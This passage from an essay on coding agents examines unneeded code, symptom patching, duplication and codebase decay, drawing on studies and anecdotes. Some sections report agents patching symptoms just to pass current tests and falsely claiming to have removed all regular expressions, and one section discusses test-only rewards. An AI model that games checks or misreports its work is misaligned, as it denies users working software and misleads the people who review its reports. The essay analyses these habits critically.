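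Jiang and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and say it exists only in developers' minds, but their own remedy suggests that some of it is in the code. They have the agent practise by rewriting a project's existing functions, comparing its versions with the originals and recording what it got wrong. Agents with these notes solved more tasks than agents using any of the alternative methods. The agent could evidently learn some unwritten rules from code, but it had to make mistakes to discover that they existed. This fits research cited in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which found that language models are good at spotting violations of architectural decisions they can infer from the code and worse when a decision is implicit.

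Maintainers often leave no trace of their reasons, and those reasons can't be recovered from the project's practice. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers gave no explanation for 38.8% of the rejections examined. Most of the pull requests in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) ended without any comment or review. Some of those decisions probably depended on what the maintainers thought belonged in the project, which the next contributor, human or agent, will have to guess. The village hall's volunteer could record the blocked emails in one sentence, but only if it occurs to the volunteer that an agent might try them again.

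## Why agents add workarounds and code the project does not need

An agent that never learns about the village hall's blocked emails will almost certainly add them again. But agents also write unneeded code when they have all the information they need. Some of this code consists of workarounds, which get past an obstacle without removing its cause or guard against a case that does not arise. The rest duplicates existing code, or adds infrastructure or features that nobody requested. Distinguishing these kinds is useful because an instruction that prevents one may encourage another.

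### Patching a symptom

Suppose the booking page stores times in UTC, which doesn't change with the seasons, and displays them without converting to local time. When the clocks go forward in spring, every new booking appears an hour early. An agent could repair the page by adding an hour to the times it displays. The secretary's weekly list would still be wrong, and the page would be wrong again when the clocks go back in October. Converting to local time wherever the program displays a time would remove the cause.

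*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, from February 2026, describes this habit in detail. An academic spent at least 15 hours a day with coding agents, mainly Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 and occasionally Codex running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, building a Python program to analyse code in a special-purpose language. The program had to tell whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agent tried to do this with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. It recognised that patterns weren't enough, but it then added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable.

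When the academic asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could sometimes find it. It then often replied that removing the cause would be a lot of work, and proposed a simpler downstream fix that handled little beyond the failing example. The academic calls this "close the issue" mode, in which the agent looks for the smallest patch that passes the current tests, without changing the design. This is one person's experience, under time pressure, with models that are now several generations old.

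Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, list the same habit among the ways that repairs become bloated. They describe a repair that catches an error in the functions that call a faulty function, instead of correcting the faulty function itself. They based the list on earlier research and didn't count how often each pattern occurs.

### A guard that can never run

A programmer had a frontier model write a change of just over 200 lines for a work project. The change included a 24-line function that makes user-supplied text safe to put in an HTTP header, a line of information sent with a web page. Without this treatment, a malicious user could insert extra headers.

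The function first removes control characters, such as tabs and line breaks, which have codes below 32. It then replaces slashes with underscores. Finally, it replaces every remaining character except letters, digits and a few symbols with a percent sign followed by the character's code in hexadecimal (base 16). For example, a space has the code 32, or 20 in hexadecimal, so it becomes "%20".

The encoding requires two hexadecimal digits, but codes below 16 have only one. The model therefore included a helper that adds a leading zero, so that a tab, whose code is 9, would become "%09" instead of "%9". But the first step has already removed every character with a code below 32, including tabs. Accented letters and other characters outside the basic set take up several bytes, each with a value of at least 128. The helper never receives a number below 32, so it never adds a zero.

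The helper would matter, however, if somebody later changed the first step to let tabs through. Without the helper, a tab followed by the digit 5 would become "%95", which a receiving program would decode as a different character. Deleting the helper would make the last step depend on the first step filtering out tabs, and whoever edited the first step might not notice that dependency.

The programmer avoided the dilemma by replacing the handwritten encoding with an existing library function, which does its own padding. This removed 15 lines, about 8% of the whole change. The library function encodes a few characters that could have stayed as they were, but the result is still valid. It was reasonable for the handwritten encoder to include padding, but the project didn't need another encoder.

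The programmer had already accepted the model's version, because it worked and its tests covered the right cases. The problem was discovered only because the project automatically checks that tests run every statement, and no test could reach the leading zero.

### Duplicates and extra features

Agents often rewrite code they have just read. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 chains of five related tasks in real Python libraries. From the second task on, a good solution would call functions the agent had written earlier in the chain. The instructions listed those functions and encouraged the agent to reuse them.

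In eight combinations of model and harness, including ones with GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3, agents looked at the code of at least 98.9% of the relevant functions but called only 67% to 86% of them. A reference solution determined which functions were relevant, so an agent may sometimes have had a good reason not to call one. But when agents didn't call a function, they were much more likely to duplicate its logic, and the duplicates built up from task to task.

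Agents can also leave old code in place and build around it. Al Hasan and Biswas mention an agent that generated outdated wrappers for a deployment script instead of updating the existing function.

A model can add unrequested features even when fixing a small bug. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in short, working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. For one bug that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validated the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line repair passed the same five tests.

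The researchers also had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 most bloated working repairs from five frontier models. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the whole task again instead of repairing the existing solution, and 24% added features such as plots or reports. Some repairs fell into more than one group. These 530 were roughly the most bloated 6% of working repairs, so the percentages don't describe a typical one.

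### The Greenhouse case

Unneeded infrastructure can waste much more time than a redundant check. In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), Jochen Lillich, a former operations engineer, describes losing a day in August. An agent was doing most of the coding for Lillich's side project Greenhouse, a simple interactive website that connects to the streaming service Twitch. Once the connection worked, the agent suggested a follow-up task to make it more resilient.

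Twitch can notify other programs about events on a channel, and each subscription to these notifications has an identifier. The agent proposed replacing the stored identifier with a permanent record of who owned the subscription that would remain after the login details were deleted. Its plan also included "a safe cleanup tombstone" and "independent EventSub operation fencing". These terms come from distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay consistent even when some fail. A tombstone is a marker that replaces deleted data, and fencing stops an outdated process from making changes after another has taken over.

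Lillich didn't understand the plan at all, but let it go ahead because resilience sounded desirable and Lillich trusted the model to understand Twitch's systems. The agent worked for hours, and then a separate reviewing agent found too many flaws to save the result. Lillich told the agent to try again in smaller steps.

This attempt appeared to succeed. It produced a lot of new code, with tests, for seemingly everything that could go wrong between Twitch and the website. One part handled the case where Twitch issues a login token but Greenhouse fails to store it, though on a site like this the user could presumably just reconnect the account.

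Lillich finally asked for a critical review of whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining, and the answer was an emphatic no. Working in smaller steps had made things worse by helping the agent complete a design the site didn't need. Better tests wouldn't have helped, because they would only have confirmed that the recovery code worked.

### How much of agents' code is unneeded

The best measurement so far comes from Goel, Steenhoek and Hu's *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026). They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, and reran the task's tests with one block removed at a time. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded.

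On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in each patch were unneeded. This average counts every patch equally, regardless of size. About 26% of all blocks were unneeded, so larger patches must contain a higher share. The per-patch average was 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 10% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for GPT-6 Astra and 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across the models, it rose to 20% on DeepSWE, a benchmark where agents mostly build new features. The study doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

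A block of code may be useful even if no test depends on it. Goel and colleagues therefore had GPT-6.1 Sol write extra inputs to reveal what 3,559 of the blocks that no test needed did, and compared the results with the human developer's fix.

| Effect of the block | Share of unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| Made the program behave like the developer's fix | 35.5% |
| Made the program behave differently from the developer's fix | 44.6% |
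| Mixed results, or matched the developer's fix neither with the block nor without it | 8.4% |
| Made no difference on any input | 11.5% |

The padding helper would belong in the last row. Most of the other blocks changed the program's behavior, so a reviewer can't safely skip them. About a third were probably worth having, because the developer had made the same changes without tests for them.

It is less clear whether agents add more unneeded code than people do, because neither of Goel and colleagues' two comparisons is fair enough to settle the question. Judged by the tests alone, 14% of blocks in developers' patches were unneeded, slightly more than in agents' patches. When they also counted a block as needed if it matched the developer's behaviour, the figures fell to 3% for developers and 7.5% for agents. But this stricter check uses the developer's fix as the standard, so any block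 in that fix that changes behaviour counts as needed.

The number of changed lines is a worse guide to how much unneeded code agents add. Luo and colleagues compared 28 repair systems and found that the median system changed 122% more lines than developers did. Goel and colleagues found a similar excess on the same benchmark, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation, and a maintainer might welcome both.

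None of these figures measures how often agents over-engineer a whole design, as in the elaborate booking page, because removing blocks one at a time can find an unnecessary part of a design but can't detect that the whole design is unnecessary. Goel and colleagues' method would count the booking page's queue as needed, since the rest of the program sends bookings through the queue and would break without it. The same goes for much of the Greenhouse code.

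### Building too much and redesigning too little

The agent in the Greenhouse case built too much, while the one in "close the issue" mode was too reluctant to change the design. Both mistakes might come from failing to weigh the project's constraints, such as how much harm a failure would do, how long the code has to last and who will maintain it. A failure on Lillich's website would have done too little harm to justify the recovery code. A redesign of the academic's program was worth the effort because the program had to handle many inputs besides the failing example.

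The padding helper fits this idea less well, because no fact about the project's size or risks would have shown that the helper was redundant. The model needed to connect two parts of the same short function, or to use the library.

The idea also doesn't predict which mistake an agent will make. The wording of the task may be a better guide. A request to "make this more resilient" has no natural end, because there is always another failure to prepare for, while a request to "fix this failing case" is complete as soon as the case passes. An agent that takes each request literally would over-build for the first and under-build for the second. This would explain the two cases, but they are too few to establish it.

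In either case, a general instruction to write less code would be a poor fix. It might have prevented the token-recovery code, but it would also encourage an agent to add an hour to the times on the booking page instead of correcting them throughout the program.

### Training that rewards passing tests

Goel and colleagues traced each unneeded block of code to the step that wrote it. Agents wrote 83% while constructing the fix and only 4% while debugging or exploring, so forgetting to clean up after experiments explains little of the unneeded code. Most of it was already there when the agent's own tests first passed, so later polishing doesn't explain most of it either.

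Training is a more promising explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on tests, an unneeded check doesn't lower it and may occasionally turn a failing answer into a passing one. A downstream patch also scores as well as a fix to the root cause if both pass. Such scoring would therefore not discourage over-building or patching symptoms.

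Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the reward on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They measured how much of a function the model changed, counting inserted, deleted and replaced words and symbols, and subtracted the amount that the smallest repair required. If this excess is e, a repair that passed the tests earned

r = 0.1 − e

and a failed repair earned −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure.

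On kinds of bugs absent from the training data, the model trained this way had an average excess of 0.050. A model rewarded only for correctness had an excess of 0.189 and fixed slightly fewer bugs. Rewarding correctness alone evidently doesn't remove the habit of making bulky repairs, but it may not create it either, because the comparison is between two rewards and the model could have had the habit already. Companies also don't publish the full rewards they use for models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

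If extra code protected against failure, models that solve more tasks might write more of it. They did on DeepSWE, where the rank correlation between tasks solved and unneeded code was 0.59, but there was essentially no relationship on SWE-bench Verified.

Other parts of training may contribute. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, suggests two plausible causes of verbose code. Training on human preferences can reward longer answers, and a popular reinforcement learning method tends to lengthen responses, especially wrong ones. However, the research behind these two explanations didn't examine code quality. The academic in the two-week account suspects the training data, since programmers often write quick patches to meet deadlines. That is a guess, but a model trained on such code could easily pick up the style.

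### Deference to existing code

An agent may also leave duplicated code alone because it treats the project as somebody else's. The best evidence is a test in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which Willison (2026) quoted in November. Anthropic gave the model small coding tasks in which it could merge duplicated code into one shared function. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in fewer than 10% of runs. When the prompt called it "the owner and long-term maintainer of this codebase" and left the design up to it, the figure rose to about 75%.

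The added sentence didn't point out any duplication or explain how to remove it, yet the model merged the code in most runs. It must already have been able to find the duplicates and combine them. In those runs at least, the low default rate reflects a tendency to leave the structure alone, not a lack of ability.

Ownership itself may not have made the difference, because the sentence also tells the model that it will maintain the code for a long time and that it may change the design. Permission to change the design might work equally well without any mention of ownership. The tasks were also small, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would remove an unnecessary queue from a finished program.

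Ma and colleagues also think the problem is disposition, based on a test with Qwen3.7-plus. The model reused 30% of its own relevant functions when the instructions didn't mention them, 68% when the instructions included a short list of them, and 29% when it was given the complete source code instead. If the model had only lacked information, the source code should have helped. But only the short list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the improvement.

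Deference doesn't explain GPT-5.4's 60 extra lines, because many models in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment freely rewrote functions that the prompt presented as the user's own. The prompt's wording, "Fix and complete my function", may have encouraged this. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 model settings, and the share of bugs fixed rose by 2.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that requests for minimal patches had little effect on repairs in whole projects, so the instruction may work less well on larger jobs.

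Deference is often the right default. A contractor who restructures a client's program without asking can cause serious trouble, and such changes would count as a fault in the studies of over-editing. When given the ownership sentence, Fable 5.2 sometimes made related fixes that nobody had asked for. If the village hall's secretary used that sentence, the agent might merge two copies of the date-checking code but also rearrange a form that the volunteer knew how to maintain.

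### Missing facts about scale and risk

The most natural explanation for unneeded infrastructure is that the agent lacks facts, such as the hall's forty bookings a week. Anthropic advises users to give Claude Fable 5 the reason for a request, because the model tends to do better when it understands the purpose. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar writes in the company's field guide to Fable that it was the first model whose work was limited mainly by Shihipar's own ability to clarify the unknowns.

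But missing facts don't explain the other cases well. In the two-week account, the agent sometimes found the root cause and still chose not to fix it. Everything that made the padding redundant was in the same 24 lines. By its own account, the Greenhouse model had the information that the website wasn't safety-critical. An agent can have a fact available without using it in the design, just as GPT-5.5 broke constraints in its instructions during the SWE-Gate experiments.

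Fable 5 is more likely to tidy or refactor code unasked at higher effort settings. As a more direct remedy, Anthropic also suggests prompting it not to design for hypothetical future needs or add "error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that cannot happen". This is good advice, but to follow it the model must work out which scenarios cannot happen. For the padding helper, that meant tracing every possible character through the function.

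A vague request for quality may even make the code worse. Kadam tested several models and found that asking for better code in a single attempt increased the number of problems reported by static analysis, which inspects code without running it, but hardly changed the code's complexity. Telling a model to keep the original code, or that it owns the project, at least gives some guidance on which changes to make.

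### The pull of technical vocabulary

Lillich asked the model what had gone wrong. According to its reply, using the language of distributed systems had led it towards protocol refinements far beyond what Greenhouse needed.

Terms such as "tombstone" and "fencing" in a plan may prompt the model to write elaborate protection against failure, because they usually appear in discussions of systems that need it. The plan also stays in the conversation, so these words can influence hours of coding. Reviewing agents may also contribute. Willison quotes an account of an Anthropic project in which engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering in response to reviewers' hypothetical concerns.

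But the model's explanation is weak evidence. The model produced a plausible reason after Lillich had made clear that the result was a failure, and it may have had no reliable way to identify the real cause. In the two-week account, an agent claimed to have removed all its regular expressions when some remained, and when challenged it gave reasons the academic considered arbitrary. Even if the vocabulary and the design did occur together, the model may have used those terms because it was already tending toward that kind of design.

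To separate these possibilities, researchers could give an agent the same website and requirements in two wordings and compare the programs over many runs. One wording would use the language of distributed systems, and the other would use plain words such as "if the Twitch connection fails, let the user reconnect". Konrad and colleagues' three chatbot prompts come close to this experiment, but they asked for different features.

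### Disposition and ability

Several results suggest that agents could avoid much of this code with the abilities they already have. One sentence greatly changed how often Fable 5.2 merged duplicates. Zhu and colleagues found that training a small add-on to Qwen3-4B reduced excess edits almost as much as retraining the whole model. They concluded that minimal editing is mostly a preference, not a new skill. The Greenhouse model rejected its own code as soon as Lillich asked whether it was worth keeping, although the question was somewhat leading.

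Agents are less good at finding all the code they should remove. Goel and colleagues asked 17 models to justify every block of their finished patches and drop any they couldn't justify. By the stricter check, the models dropped only 36% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of the blocks they dropped were needed. The low removal rate suggests that not being asked is only part of why agents leave unneeded code in.

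Finding a better design may be even harder. The academic repeatedly asked the agent, Opus 4.5, for the most general way to implement a feature and got unsatisfying answers, including that the problem was a fundamental limit of static analysis. Once the academic supplied a high-level idea, the agent implemented it efficiently. It apparently couldn't find the better design on its own, and it isn't clear how far the strongest models of late 2026 have improved on this.

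The secretary could copy Anthropic's ownership sentence into the brief without knowing how to program, but would find it much harder to suggest that a single database rule could prevent double bookings and make the queue unnecessary.

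## What happens to a codebase as unsupervised changes accumulate

One unneeded check or misplaced function rarely does much harm. But suppose the village hall's secretary keeps asking an agent for small improvements to the booking page, and nobody reads the code. Each change builds on the earlier ones, so their flaws can add up to a problem that no single change would reveal.

### Drifting copies and hidden coupling

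Suppose the booking page has the hall's session times written into its code. The secretary asks for a printable weekly sheet, and later for a page for the screen in the entrance. Each time, the agent copies the session times into a new file instead of having all the pages share one list. In the autumn the committee moves the start of the evening session from 6 p.m. to 7 p.m. The agent searches for "18:00" and corrects two files, but misses the entrance screen's file, where the time is written as "6 pm". The screen now shows the wrong time, and its old test still passes.

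The more copies of a piece of code there are, the more likely an agent is to miss one when correcting them. If it had an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, it would correct all of them 86% of the time when there were three, but only 60% of the time when there were ten.

Two parts of a program are coupled if changing one means having to change the other. Usually the link is visible because one part calls or imports the other. When there is no visible link, the coupling is hidden. Suppose the hall has nine daytime sessions, numbered 1 to 9, and the evening is session 10. The secretary wants evening bookings in bold on the weekly sheet, so the agent writes code that prints session 10 in bold. Then the committee adds an early morning session, and the evening becomes session 11. The sheet now prints an ordinary one-hour booking in bold. The code for session times doesn't refer to the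 sheet, so an agent adding a session has no obvious reason to open the sheet's file.

Agents can also spread a bad pattern by following it. An agent that finds three copies of the session times may treat copying as the project's convention and add a fourth.

### One feature in CCMenu

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes catching flaws like these as they appeared. Doernenburg had agents add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a team's latest software builds have succeeded. CCMenu already supported GitHub, a similar service. The first attempt used Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the Windsurf editor, and a later one used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

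Both services let a program identify its user by sending a token, but requests for public information don't need one. CCMenu is written in Swift, which lets programmers mark a value as optional and then makes them handle the case where it is missing. The agent in Windsurf marked the token as optional in the function that builds each request, but as required in the functions that call it. This caused a compiler error as soon as another part of the program called those functions with a token that might be missing.

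Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which changed the program to send an empty string whenever there was no token. This compiled and more or less worked. But the program now had two ways of representing a missing token, and every call needed the same patch. Any later code that checks only whether a token exists would mistake the empty string for a real token. The proper fix was to mark the token as optional in the calling functions too, which takes one question mark in each declaration.

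Agents also wrote new code to build web addresses in several places, although CCMenu already had functions for this. Some of the new code left out a setting in the existing functions that lets developers redirect requests during testing.

Doernenburg calls the exercise an anecdote. Sonnet 4.5 needed less correction than Sonnet 3.5, and the improvement was large enough that Doernenburg started using Claude Code regularly. Because Doernenburg kept correcting the flaws, we can't learn from the account how CCMenu would have fared if those flaws had stayed in the code.

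### Repeated changes with nobody correcting them

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. At the first step, an agent builds a small program from a specification. At each later step, it gets a new specification and has to extend its own earlier code, including any flaws, with no memory of the previous conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the structure and has to build on it in later steps.

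In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The next step adds JavaScript and C++. Later steps add searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rework much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few large functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple yes-or-no decision. Each function f has a "mass" of

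mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 8 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

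Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options. By the last step, the agent had replaced the library with its own code, which handled seven options in seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of using a shared function.

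Most of the growth in verbosity came from code duplication, which nearly doubled between the first step and the last. The density of other wasteful patterns barely changed.

### How the agents compare with people

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The table gives the average scores, where lower is better.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
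| Human projects, latest version | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 15 models, basic prompt | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, basic prompt | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5, basic prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt against bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the code in the human projects. Erosion also rose about five times as much per step as in the human code, and verbosity rose between six and seven times as much.

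The "per step" part of this comparison is weak. An agent's step adds a substantial feature, while a human project's step is the interval between two commits chosen at random from its history, which might contain a tiny correction or a year of work. The human projects are also maintained software, whereas the agents wrote small new programs for 36 problems chosen to punish poor design, which nobody asked people to solve. The share of projects that got worse is a somewhat fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects and erosion in 53%.

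The basic prompt also made erosion more likely. Its instructions were to write a program that satisfied the specification completely, followed by "That is all you need to do." When the prompt instead listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and unnecessary checks, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell below that of the human projects. So the finding that agents' code is twice as eroded depends heavily on the prompt.

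With the better prompt, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of steps instead of 14.8%, and each step cost about 11% more. Programs started out cleaner but usually still got worse from step to step, although GPT-5.4's programs improved. An instruction can evidently change how an agent writes new code, but it is much less effective at making the agent reorganise old code when a new feature doesn't fit.

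Newer models didn't always write tidier code. OpenAI's erosion score improved from 0.73 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's worsened from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. The study doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Flaws in finished projects

Small benchmark programs might exaggerate or understate the problem. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, April 2026) examined projects closer to commercial software. One of the researchers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to create ten projects, including an online shop, a social app and a point-of-sale system. The projects averaged 16,965 lines of code and met 91% of their requirements. Cursor chose the language model automatically, so the results can't be attributed to any particular model.

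The researcher wrote none of the code but supervised closely, reviewing the requirements and task list, having Cursor build one feature at a time, and testing each feature and reporting any faults before moving on. An earlier attempt with looser prompting had produced programs that failed to run or had serious logical errors as they grew. The supervision focused almost entirely on whether the features worked. The published prompts contain no requests to remove duplication or split up large functions, and Kashif and colleagues suggest adding a design review in future.

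Kashif and colleagues removed 1,612 false positives, a third of the issues that SonarQube, a static analysis tool, had reported in the ten projects. That left 3,193 issues, or about 19 per thousand lines, which varied widely in importance. SonarQube rated 318 of them, about two per thousand lines, as critical or worse. Another 540 were all for components written with the React library that didn't declare what kind of data they expected.

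A second tool, CodeScene, which focuses more on the structure of the code, reported 1,305 issues, most commonly duplication. A vocabulary app, for example, had separate functions for creating easy, medium and hard quizzes, and three more for generating the possible answers. These six functions contained about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones. Anyone who fixes a fault in the easy quiz has to remember to fix it in the other two. The copies still match, as the hall's three lists of session times did at first.

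It isn't clear whether 19 issues per thousand lines is a lot, because Kashif and colleagues didn't run the tools on comparable human-written projects. They note that duplication and poor error handling are also among the most common problems in software written by people. They examined each project only when it was finished, so their figures describe the code before any later changes, not how those changes would affect it.

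*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) includes a human baseline, but only for 90 small programming contest problems. It compares five models' solutions with one human solution per problem, counting code smells, which are structural features that often indicate a design problem. The largest open model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, wrote 11 overlong functions, while people wrote one. But people produced four examples of another smell, in which an object stores data that only some of its functions use, and the models produced none. These counts are tiny, and contest entrants have little reason to write maintainable code.

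For larger programs, Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer. It built five kinds of program, including a Pac-Man game and an online bookshop, with four increasingly demanding prompts for each. The prompts told the agents to divide the code into modules because, in early trials, they had tended to put everything in one place. The agents created separate files but often scattered related behaviour across them. Zhu and colleagues call this a "modular mirage", and it is likely to create hidden coupling.

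The number of architectural smells rose with the number of lines of code, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a law that quality falls as volume rises, but they didn't adjust the number of smells for program size. If every thousand lines contained exactly five smells, the correlation would be perfect even though the code in larger programs was no worse. The multi-agent experiment also had no human comparison and used a single model that is now old.

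### Established projects that adopted agents

The best evidence against rapid decay comes from real projects. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) studied 74 open-source Java projects that had started using coding agents and 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. It identified the first group by context files and by commits that credited an agent as co-author. It compared how the two groups changed over the same months, from six months before adoption to six months after. This comparison removes any trend that both groups share, such as software's tendency to get messier with age.

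Larsen and Moghaddam counted four kinds of architectural smell. Three concern how packages depend on one another, and the fourth is an oversized package with too many responsibilities. By far the most common was the cyclic dependency, where packages depend on each other in a circle, so developers can't easily change one alone. After adoption, code grew 12.8% more than in the comparison group, but the number of smells grew only 1.1% more, which is indistinguishable from zero. Smells per line fell by 6.7%, but they warn that this isn't an improvement in architecture, since the fall comes entirely from the extra code.

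The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Within the margin of error, the number of code smells could have fallen by about 8% or risen by about 11%. The analysis tool also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, and six months is a short time in the life of a program. These were mature projects whose structure people had already established, and maintainers presumably still reviewed many of the changes, so the agents had some supervision.

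*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) also found that agents seldom break the visible structure of a project. The study collected 184 rules from context files about which parts of a program may import which others, then checked 7,480 later commits against them and found 14 new violations. Violations occurred in 0.29% of agent-assisted commits and 0.16% of the rest, but 14 cases are too few to establish a difference. Older code was a bigger problem, because it already broke 33 of the rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken.

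Code inside the packages may be deteriorating more than the boundaries between them. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, in which code volume rose by 28.6%, static analysis warnings by 30%, and complexity by 41%. Warnings grew about as fast as the code, but complexity grew faster. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but haven't tested, that agents may write more tangled code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. This would fit the bloated main functions in SlopCodeBench.

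Neither of these studies of real projects can detect hidden coupling, because both rely on visible links. For example, the weekly sheet looks for session 10 but doesn't import anything from the code that numbers the sessions. The tool also records no dependency between two copies of the same rule. An agent that copies code instead of sharing it may even produce fewer visible dependencies, which would make its architecture look better.

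### Staff opinion at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026. Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can run it, understand it and build on it. The company says its staff don't fully agree, and it expected Claude's code to be better than theirs within a year.

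These engineers work with the code every day and can judge things that no tool measures, such as whether a design suits its purpose. But their assessment is an impression reported by the company that sells the model, with no published survey or blind comparison to support it. It also describes code that skilled engineers direct and review, with a second Claude checking every change, so it might not apply to a secretary who can't read the code.

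The volume of code also matters. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Even if each line is as good as before, each engineer has to keep track of eight times as many new flaws per day.

### Whether tidiness still matters

One view is that keeping code tidy mainly benefits human readers, who no longer need to read it. Rules against duplication were meant to help human maintainers, who forget where the copies are and take a long time to find them. An agent can search every file in seconds and correct all the copies at once. If a program becomes too tangled to change, its owner can have an agent rewrite it, since agents can now port half a million lines in under two weeks.

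Orlanski and colleagues have some evidence for this position, although they don't argue for it. They calculated how well a program's erosion predicted the results of the next step. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate (−0.018) and a weak one with cost (0.167), so agents spent slightly more on badly eroded programs. The number of lines predicted cost much better (0.502). These results therefore only weakly support Morris's claim that agents work faster in well-structured code.

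However, these programs went through at most eight steps, and nearly all of them were fairly eroded, so there were few tidy ones to compare them with. The steps also vary in difficulty, which could hide a real effect. Decay might start to hurt only after fifty changes, or in a program ten times the size.

Agents can also clean up code on a scale that people can't. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the same work would have taken a person four years. But the job needed an engineer to oversee it, and errors are easy to count, whereas a rule that exists in three slightly different versions may not produce an error.

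Hidden coupling is the main reason to doubt that agents can cope with unlimited disorder. A search works only if the agent knows what to search for. An agent looking for the evening session would have to think of "18:00", "6 pm" and the number 10, and 10 could mean many other things. Otherwise the agent has to read the whole program and work out what each part assumes about the others. That gets harder as the program outgrows the context window, and Ghimire and Damian cite research in which agents struggled to keep a stable picture of a program's architecture.

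SlopCodeBench's results are consistent with this. From the first step to the last, the average cost of a step rose 2.2 times, and the rate at which agents passed all the tests of the main new features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Later steps also require more complicated features, so these results don't show how much of the decline comes from the state of the code. Giving agents the same request for a tidy and a tangled version of one program would test this much more directly.

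Starting again also requires a reliable description of what the program should do. Bun had its old source code and an enormous test suite. After a year of unsupervised changes, the code may be the only record of the program's behaviour, and an agent rewriting it would have to decide which behaviours were deliberate and which were mistakes. It would also have to preserve the stored data, since nobody can regenerate a year of bookings.

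These difficulties are manageable for a program as small as the village hall's. An agent can read a few hundred lines in full before every change, so it is much more likely to notice that the weekly sheet depends on the session numbers. The argument for tidy code is stronger for one of the 17,000-line projects made with Cursor. But even the hall can't just rebuild its page from the secretary's original 60-word brief. The new page would start the evening session at whatever time the agent guessed, and it would lose every correction the secretary had requested since, unless somebody had kept a list.

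## What a knowledgeable person adds

The village hall's secretary knows how the hall takes bookings, and the volunteer knows how the website works. Suppose the hall can spare only one of them to supervise the agent. A large study by Anthropic gives some support for choosing the secretary, even though the job is to produce software.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyze the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.

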